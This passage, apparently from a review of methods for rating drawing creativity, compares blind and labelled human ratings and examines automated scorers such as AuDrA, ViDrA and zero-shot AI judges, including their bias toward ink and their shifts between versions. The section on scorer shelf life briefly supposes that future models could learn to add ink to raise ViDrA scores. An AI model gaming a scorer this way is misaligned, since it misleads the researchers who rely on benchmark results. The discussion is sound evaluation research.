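The texts were identical in all three groups, so the labels must have caused the differences. One label named Queneau, a famous author, and his translator, and the other named GPT-4, so part of the effect may reflect Queneau's prestige rather than a preference for human writing. Haverals and Martin tried neutral labels ("AI-authored" and "Human-authored") only on AI judges, which still favoured the text labelled as human. That result doesn't show how people would react. The task was also to match a style, not to rate creativity.

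Blind and labelled ratings measure different things, so their results can differ and both be right. If we want to know how creative a drawing is regardless of who made it, we should hide its origin from raters. If a publisher plans to print the drawings with a note that they come from an AI model, ratings with true labels will better predict readers' reactions. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, people preferred the AI text when they did not know its origin but had no clear preference when they did.

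Blinding may have worked only partly in PainterBench. The drawing tools produce perfect circles and straight lines, whereas the people in the human sample drew by hand, so some workers probably suspected that a machine had made the models' drawings. The models' real lead over the human sample is larger than reported if workers marked those drawings down for that reason, and smaller if they rated them higher just for their tidy geometry.

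Researchers could ask workers at the end who they thought had made each drawing, but they couldn't use the answers to correct the scores. A worker who loves a drawing of a snail might conclude that a person made it, and correcting for that belief would also remove some of the worker's real enjoyment. Researchers could avoid this problem by randomly assigning workers to a second group, who would see true labels while rating the 2,400 drawings in the main comparison. This would cost about $720 at PainterBench's rates, and the difference between the two groups' scores would show how much the labels matter.

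Telling raters the truth also has an ethical advantage. The phrase "the artist" will lead many workers to assume a person made the drawing, although researchers can reduce this concern by explaining the study afterwards.

### Two opposite results about people and machines

PainterBench's models beat its human sample on creativity. Rondini and colleagues, who collected ratings of 1,000 drawings, found people ahead of an image generator. The two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the result:

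| | PainterBench | Rondini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | Adults and children from several countries | 27 visual artists and 26 other adults, mostly in their twenties |
| How they drew | No time limit | Imagined pictures for 45 seconds, chose one, then drew for up to two minutes |
| Models | 14 language models, most of them released in 2026 | Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator from 2023 |
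| Instruction to the model | Make the most original drawing you can | Make a monochrome children's drawing |
| Question to raters | How creative is the idea? | Liking, vividness, originality, aesthetics and interest |

The human samples are the most obvious difference. The PainterBench paper does not say how many of its 300 human drawings are by children, but children alone probably don't explain the models' lead. If a quarter of the drawings were by children and scored half a point lower than the adults', the adults would average about 2.5, still well below the models' 2.96. To account for nearly all of the lead, half of the drawings would have to be by children and score a full point lower, and the human scores don't vary enough for that. Even with the children removed, the scores would not show how the models compare with artists, because PainterBench has no comparison group of artists.

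The models and their instructions probably matter more. Rondini and colleagues' basic prompt did not ask Stable Diffusion for anything creative or name a subject. They did not mention creativity to the human participants either, but the participants had time to think of several pictures and choose one. When the researchers added one of the participants' ideas to the prompt, such as a whale or a camping tent, the gap between Stable Diffusion and the artists roughly halved. Stable Diffusion's overall score was then statistically indistinguishable from that of the non-artists.

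This suggests that the generator mainly lacked an idea. Language models are good at coming up with ideas, and PainterBench explicitly asked for original ones. Rondini and colleagues left out newer models that handle both text and images because they could not adjust them to imitate the style of the human drawings. Their conclusion that generative AI needs human guidance to be creative therefore does not apply to the models in PainterBench.

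The rating questions may also have contributed to the conflict. Ratings of liking and aesthetics reward skill, which favours artists, while PainterBench told its workers to disregard skill. But the artists also came first on originality alone, so even allowing for some halo effect, the questions probably explain less of the conflict than the models do.

Neither study shows whether GPT-6 Astra draws more creatively than a trained artist. PainterBench's workers could rate the 548 human drawings from Rondini and colleagues' study for about $165. Someone would first have to convert the pencil lines into uniform black strokes so that workers could not tell the two sources apart at a glance, and the starting shapes would still differ. In a fairer test, artists would get the same 30 shapes, instruction and plain black line as the models, and all the drawings would be mixed together before anyone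 rated them.

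## Automated scorers trained on or checked against human ratings

Every test of this kind needs new human ratings, and many researchers would rather have a program supply them. Patterson and colleagues note that rating thousands of drawings takes time that many research groups don't have. Saving money is a weaker reason to automate the ratings for a benchmark like PainterBench, since twelve ratings for each of a new model's 150 drawings would cost about $45 at its rates. But the benchmark also saved 29,708 snapshots of drawings in progress, and human ratings for all of them would cost nearly $9,000. Some uses, such as giving people feedback while they draw, also need instant scores.

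There are two kinds of automated scorer. A *trained scorer* learns from responses that people have already rated, so it needs many ratings before it can be used. A *zero-shot judge* is a general-purpose model that gets the response and instructions, but no rated examples. Because it can score any task immediately, it is easy to use on tasks where nobody has checked its scores.

### AuDrA

AuDrA is a neural network originally trained to recognize objects in photographs. Patterson and colleagues replaced its last layer, which named the object, with one that outputs a single creativity score. They trained it on 70% of their 11,075 rated drawings, used another 10% to choose the settings, and kept the remaining 20% for testing. AuDrA received only the drawings, without the labels that the human raters had.

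They also tested it on their three smaller sets of drawings, which had new raters. The drawings made from outlines of objects also involved a new task.

| Test drawings | AuDrA's correlation with ratings | Ink's correlation with ratings | Reliability of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, same raters | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| Same task, new raters (first set) | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Same task, new raters (second set) | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
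| New task, new raters | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

AuDrA clearly outperformed a simple count of inked pixels on the original task, but it was only slightly better than that count on the new task.

AuDrA also overrated the drawings that people found least creative and underrated those they found most creative. Patterson and colleagues suggest that it was trained on few drawings at either extreme, and that it cannot recognize an idea such as a couple holding hands in the rain. Some of this would happen anyway, because a scorer that minimizes its average error gives scores closer to the average than people do. With a correlation of 0.80, drawings that people rate two standard deviations above average would typically get a score only about 1.3 standard deviations above average (2 × 0.80²). A benchmark that used such a scorer to find which model makes the best drawings would understate the differences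 between models.

Drawings by AI models are a harder test. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender found that AuDrA's scores for PainterBench's 2,100 model drawings had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the amount of ink, compared with 0.69 for human drawings. AuDrA ranked Claude Opus 5, which used the most ink, first instead of eighth. The researchers therefore decided not to use AuDrA.

### The highest correlation a scorer can reach

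Even a perfect scorer would not correlate perfectly with human ratings, because rating error weakens its correlation just as it weakens the ink count's. If the scorer's output $S$ is unrelated to that error, then for drawings with true score $T$ and an average rating $\bar{y}$ of reliability $\rho$,

$$r(S,\bar{y}) = r(S,T)\,\sqrt{\rho} \le \sqrt{\rho}.$$

PainterBench's averages have a reliability of 0.80, so no scorer can be expected to correlate with them at more than √0.80 = 0.89.

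Dividing a scorer's correlation by this ceiling estimates what the correlation would be with error-free ratings. AuDrA's correlation rises from 0.80 to 0.84 on the original task and from 0.49 to 0.62 on the new task, so the noisier ratings explain only part of the drop between tasks. The correlation also drops to 0.69 on the second set with new raters, although those ratings were very reliable.

The ceiling for a perfect scorer is much higher than the correlation between one rater and the average of the others. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) reports the two separately. If one rater has reliability $\rho_1$ and the average has reliability $\rho$, the one-rater correlation should be about $\sqrt{\rho_1\rho}$. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters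 scored how fluently people spoke a second language. The formula predicts a correlation of 0.60 for one rater, close to the measured 0.62, while the ceiling is 0.99.

For PainterBench's creativity ratings, the figures are:

| Comparison | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| One worker with another | 0.25 |
| One worker with the average of twelve others | 0.45 |
| A perfect scorer with the average of twelve | 0.89 |

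A scorer with a correlation of 0.50 would therefore "beat" a human worker while missing most of what the workers agree on. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) shows that agreement between two raters understates the ceiling on a scorer's performance, especially when the raters are noisy. The same point applies to a drawing classifier mentioned in *Simple Lines, Big Ideas* (2025), whose developers reported that it exceeded average human agreement.

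Correcting for noise doesn't show whether the scorer matches the right raters. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one AI judge with two panels that rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowd workers. Both panels' averages were reliable, so noise alone doesn't explain the low correlations. Reporting either panel alone would give a misleading impression of how well the judge agrees with "humans".

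### ViDrA and the problem of new models

Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender built their own scorer, ViDrA, which uses an existing image model to turn each drawing into a long list of numbers and a form of regression to predict the creativity score from them. Trained on the AuDrA drawings, it reached a correlation of 0.86 on held-out human drawings. On drawings by AI models, the correlation fell to 0.75, and the scores still correlated with ink at 0.77.

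The researchers then refitted the regression on workers' ratings of the AI models' drawings. The refitted version, ViDrA-adapted, reached about 0.84 on drawings not used in the fitting, close to the ceiling of 0.89. But its scores still correlate with ink, at 0.70 according to the paper's main text or 0.64 according to its appendix.

Some correlation with ink is legitimate, because the workers' own ratings correlate with it at 0.40. A scorer that weighed ink exactly as the workers did would show a slightly higher figure, about 0.40/0.84 = 0.48, because its scores contain no rating noise. ViDrA-adapted seems to rely on ink more than that. (The comparison is rough, because the scorers' figures are rank correlations and the workers' figure is not.)

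A benchmark also needs to score models that did not exist when its scorer was trained. To imitate this, the researchers ran a *leave-one-model-out* test. They fitted the regression on the drawings of 13 models, scored the 14th model's drawings, and repeated this until each model had been left out once. The scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the workers' ratings and ranked the models almost exactly as the workers had (0.99). Leaving out one starting shape at a time gave a correlation of 0.84.

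These results show that the scorer can place a model correctly among the others without being trained on that model's drawings. They are weaker evidence that it scores individual drawings accurately. Differences between models account for about 59% of the variance in PainterBench's scores, so a scorer that gave each drawing its model's average rating would reach a correlation of √0.59 = 0.77. If ViDrA-adapted gets the models' averages right, its overall correlation of 0.83 implies a correlation of only about 0.5 among drawings by the same model. Rating error would limit even a perfect scorer to about 0.7 on such drawings.

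The test also provides little evidence about how the scorer would rate models that draw in a new way. When the researchers left out GPT-5.6 Luna, the training data still included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on the same day. Leaving out all of a company's models would be a stricter test. Only leaving out the newest and strongest models tests how well the scorer works as models improve.

Evidence from text gives reason for caution, because AI judges trained on weaker language models' answers did not generalize reliably to stronger models' answers in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025). No training method or model family was consistently better. Nobody had trained the 14 tested models to score well on ViDrA-adapted, but future developers might train theirs to do so, and those models could learn to add ink if extra ink raises the score.

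In a side experiment on what information Luna needed while drawing, PainterBench used the original ViDrA instead of human ratings. Showing Luna the current canvas raised its average score from 0.77 to 0.84. Scores from this version of ViDrA closely track the amount of ink, so we can't tell whether Luna's drawings became more creative or just fuller.

Automated scorers may be more reliable for comparing drawings of the same kind, such as AI drawings with other AI drawings. In the study by Nath and colleagues, experts and automated tools disagreed about how AI drawings compare with human ones, but both gave older children higher scores than younger ones and ranked the three prompts for the AI drawings in the same order.

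### Asking a general model to judge

*How LLMs See Creativity* (June 2026) tested six models as zero-shot judges of two collections. One had 992 images that DALL-E 3 made from people's ideas, rated by three trained raters. The other had 1,500 human sketches from the AuDrA collection, 500 from each of three starting shapes. Each judge received a picture and short instructions, and answered with a number from 1 to 5. The last row of the table shows how well *edge density*, a simple measure of how much of a picture is edges, predicted the ratings.

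| Judge | Correlation with ratings of AI images | Correlation with ratings of sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| GLM-5v Turbo | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Edge density | 0.17 | 0.64 |

The results for the AI images are impressive because edge density had little to do with the ratings and the ceiling on correlation with the human averages was only 0.81, given their reliability of 0.66. On the sketches, five of the six judges predicted the human ratings less well than edge density did. Their scores still captured something besides edge density, since their correlations with the human ratings were 0.17 to 0.56 after adjusting for it.

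Accuracy also depended on the starting shape. GLM-5v Turbo's correlation was 0.66 for one shape and 0.36 for another. If a benchmark used such a judge to compare starting shapes, differences in the judge's accuracy could look like differences in the drawings.

Letting the model judges reason before answering did not help. In six comparisons, the correlation with human ratings rose by at most 0.012 and fell by as much as 0.075. The written reasoning showed what the judges took each sketch to depict. Their ratings correlated with people's at 0.49 when they identified the subject correctly and at 0.43 when they got it wrong. The correlation was highest, at 0.55, for the 82 sketches whose subject people could not agree on. The paper suggests that people and models both rely on the structure of a drawing when they can't tell what it shows. That would explain the agreement, but raters were told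 to judge the idea, and a judge is unlikely to be doing that if it hasn't recognized the idea.

All six judges gave the AI images higher average ratings than people did (2.67 to 3.63, against 2.39) and the sketches lower ones (1.79 to 2.19, against 2.95), so they would be poor choices for comparing AI images with human sketches. The gap for sketches may be overstated, however, because the human scores came from a rater model and had been rescaled to run from 1 to 5, so 2.95 is not a plain average rating. PainterBench's workers gave 300 drawings from the same collection an average of 2.39, which is much closer to the judges' figures.

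### Judges on contested items

A single correlation also combines items on which people agree with items on which they don't. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of item in three sets of software engineering ratings. In one set, three people rated each of 1,163 short descriptions of computer code. Nobody seems to have done the same for ratings of drawings.

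On the most contested descriptions, the AI judge appeared better than people. When human raters scored how completely a description covered the code, they agreed with one another about as much as chance would predict (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.03 for Java and −0.02 for Python). GPT-4-turbo's agreement with their median rating was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python.

He and colleagues showed that the AI judge's advantage on contested items could come from how the items were chosen. Items count as contested because two raters disagree on them, so those raters' agreement has to be poor. If they give a description a 1 and a 5, a third person who gives it a 3 will be closer to the middle than either of them, without being a better judge. To measure this effect, they put a human rater in the AI judge's place and used only the other two raters to find the contested items. The human rater led by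 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by 0.26 and 0.30 on the same items.

In another collection, six people rated 400 notes in which programmers described their changes. On the half of the notes where raters disagreed most about how well the note explained the reason for the change, GPT-4's agreement with the median human rating was 0.63, while the raters' agreement with one another was 0.40. This comparison favored GPT-4, because a median of several ratings is less noisy than one person's and so is easier to agree with. When the researchers compared each person with the median of the other five, human agreement rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's lead was no longer statistically significant.

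Across all items, the best judge from each original study scored below the comparable human figure, though the gap was not significant in one of the three collections. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better. He and colleagues recommend keeping human reviewers for contested items, some of which may have more than one defensible rating.

They also propose a summary score that gives less weight to items on which people disagree. In the collection of programmers' notes, the contested half receives only 17% of the weight. This is reasonable for testing whether a judge gets the clear cases right, but for drawings it would hide how the judge treats work that divides people, which may include the most original work. PainterBench has twelve ratings per drawing, so researchers could test this directly by using six to find the contested drawings and the other six to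 check the scorer.

### Severity and changes between versions

A judge's correlation with human scores does not show whether it is too strict, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the correlation unchanged. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 AI models score 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each model's correlation with the human scores fell between 0.47 and 0.56, but the models' average scores differed by up to 219 points. Llama 3.3 averaged 30 points above the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below.

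A new version of a judge can be much stricter or more lenient than the old one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 had, while a new version of Amazon's Nova Lite scored them 125 points higher than its predecessor. All five version changes in the study shifted the scores by more than chance would explain, and one model became unavailable partway through. The 133-point drop is 13% of the essay scale. On PainterBench, the models led the human sample by 15% of the scale. If one version of a judge had scored the people and the next version the models, a similar shift could have nearly erased that lead or almost doubled it.

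Asking the same judge several times makes its score more stable but does not remove its bias. Comparing the judge with human scores helps more. Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human scores to estimate each judge's average offset, then subtracted it from the scores of other essays. The typical error fell from 191 points to 160, or to 167 when only 10 essays were used. Subtracting a constant could not correct the remaining error, because it came from disagreements about particular essays.

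With a pass mark of 600, the old Nova Lite failed 56% of all the essays even though humans had given them passing scores. After the correction, it wrongly failed 10% but wrongly passed 16%. The human scores are an uncertain standard because they came from practice websites that did not identify the graders.

Some of Sunkavalli's results were more favorable to AI judges. He had predicted that a new version of a judge could change in severity while its agreement with people stayed the same, but agreement also changed in four of the five cases. He found no convincing evidence that severity affects which judge agrees best with people. Scoring a fixed set of 20 essays with both versions reliably detected four of the five shifts. The smallest shift, 19 points, needed about 100 essays.

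### Inherited errors and the case for auditing

The main objection to automated scorers is that they reproduce their raters' errors while looking more precise. If workers overrate drawings with more ink, a scorer trained on their ratings will learn to do the same. It will give a drawing the same score every time, so there is no spread in its scores to warn the reader. ViDrA-adapted seems to have exaggerated the link between ink and ratings. A zero-shot judge isn't trained on a particular panel's ratings, but it has biases of its own.

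Defenders can reply that a consistent scorer is easier to examine than a crowd. A researcher can give ViDrA sparse and dense versions of the same thousand drawings and measure the effect of ink in minutes, without the fatigue or memory of earlier versions that could affect human raters. Sunkavalli's 12 judges scored every essay at least three times, apart from one gap when a model was withdrawn from the later English tests, and the study cost about $460. Because Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender have released ViDrA, anyone can keep using the same version, which is not possible with a commercial model once its provider changes or withdraws it.

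The reply is convincing for errors that someone thinks to look for. However, an audit can show only that a scorer gives higher scores to drawings with more ink. Human ratings are needed to determine whether it favors ink too much, and they must include drawings from the new models that the scorer will judge.

For such a check, workers could rate 30 of a new model's drawings, mixed with 30 older drawings so that the standardized ratings remain comparable. With twelve ratings per drawing, this would cost about $18 at PainterBench's rates. If ViDrA-adapted's errors were about as large on the new drawings as on the old ones, 30 drawings would be enough to estimate its average error for that model to within about 0.03 on the 0–1 scale. That is accurate enough to catch a mistake like AuDrA's ranking of Claude Opus 5, but not to rank two models as close as Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark 1.3.
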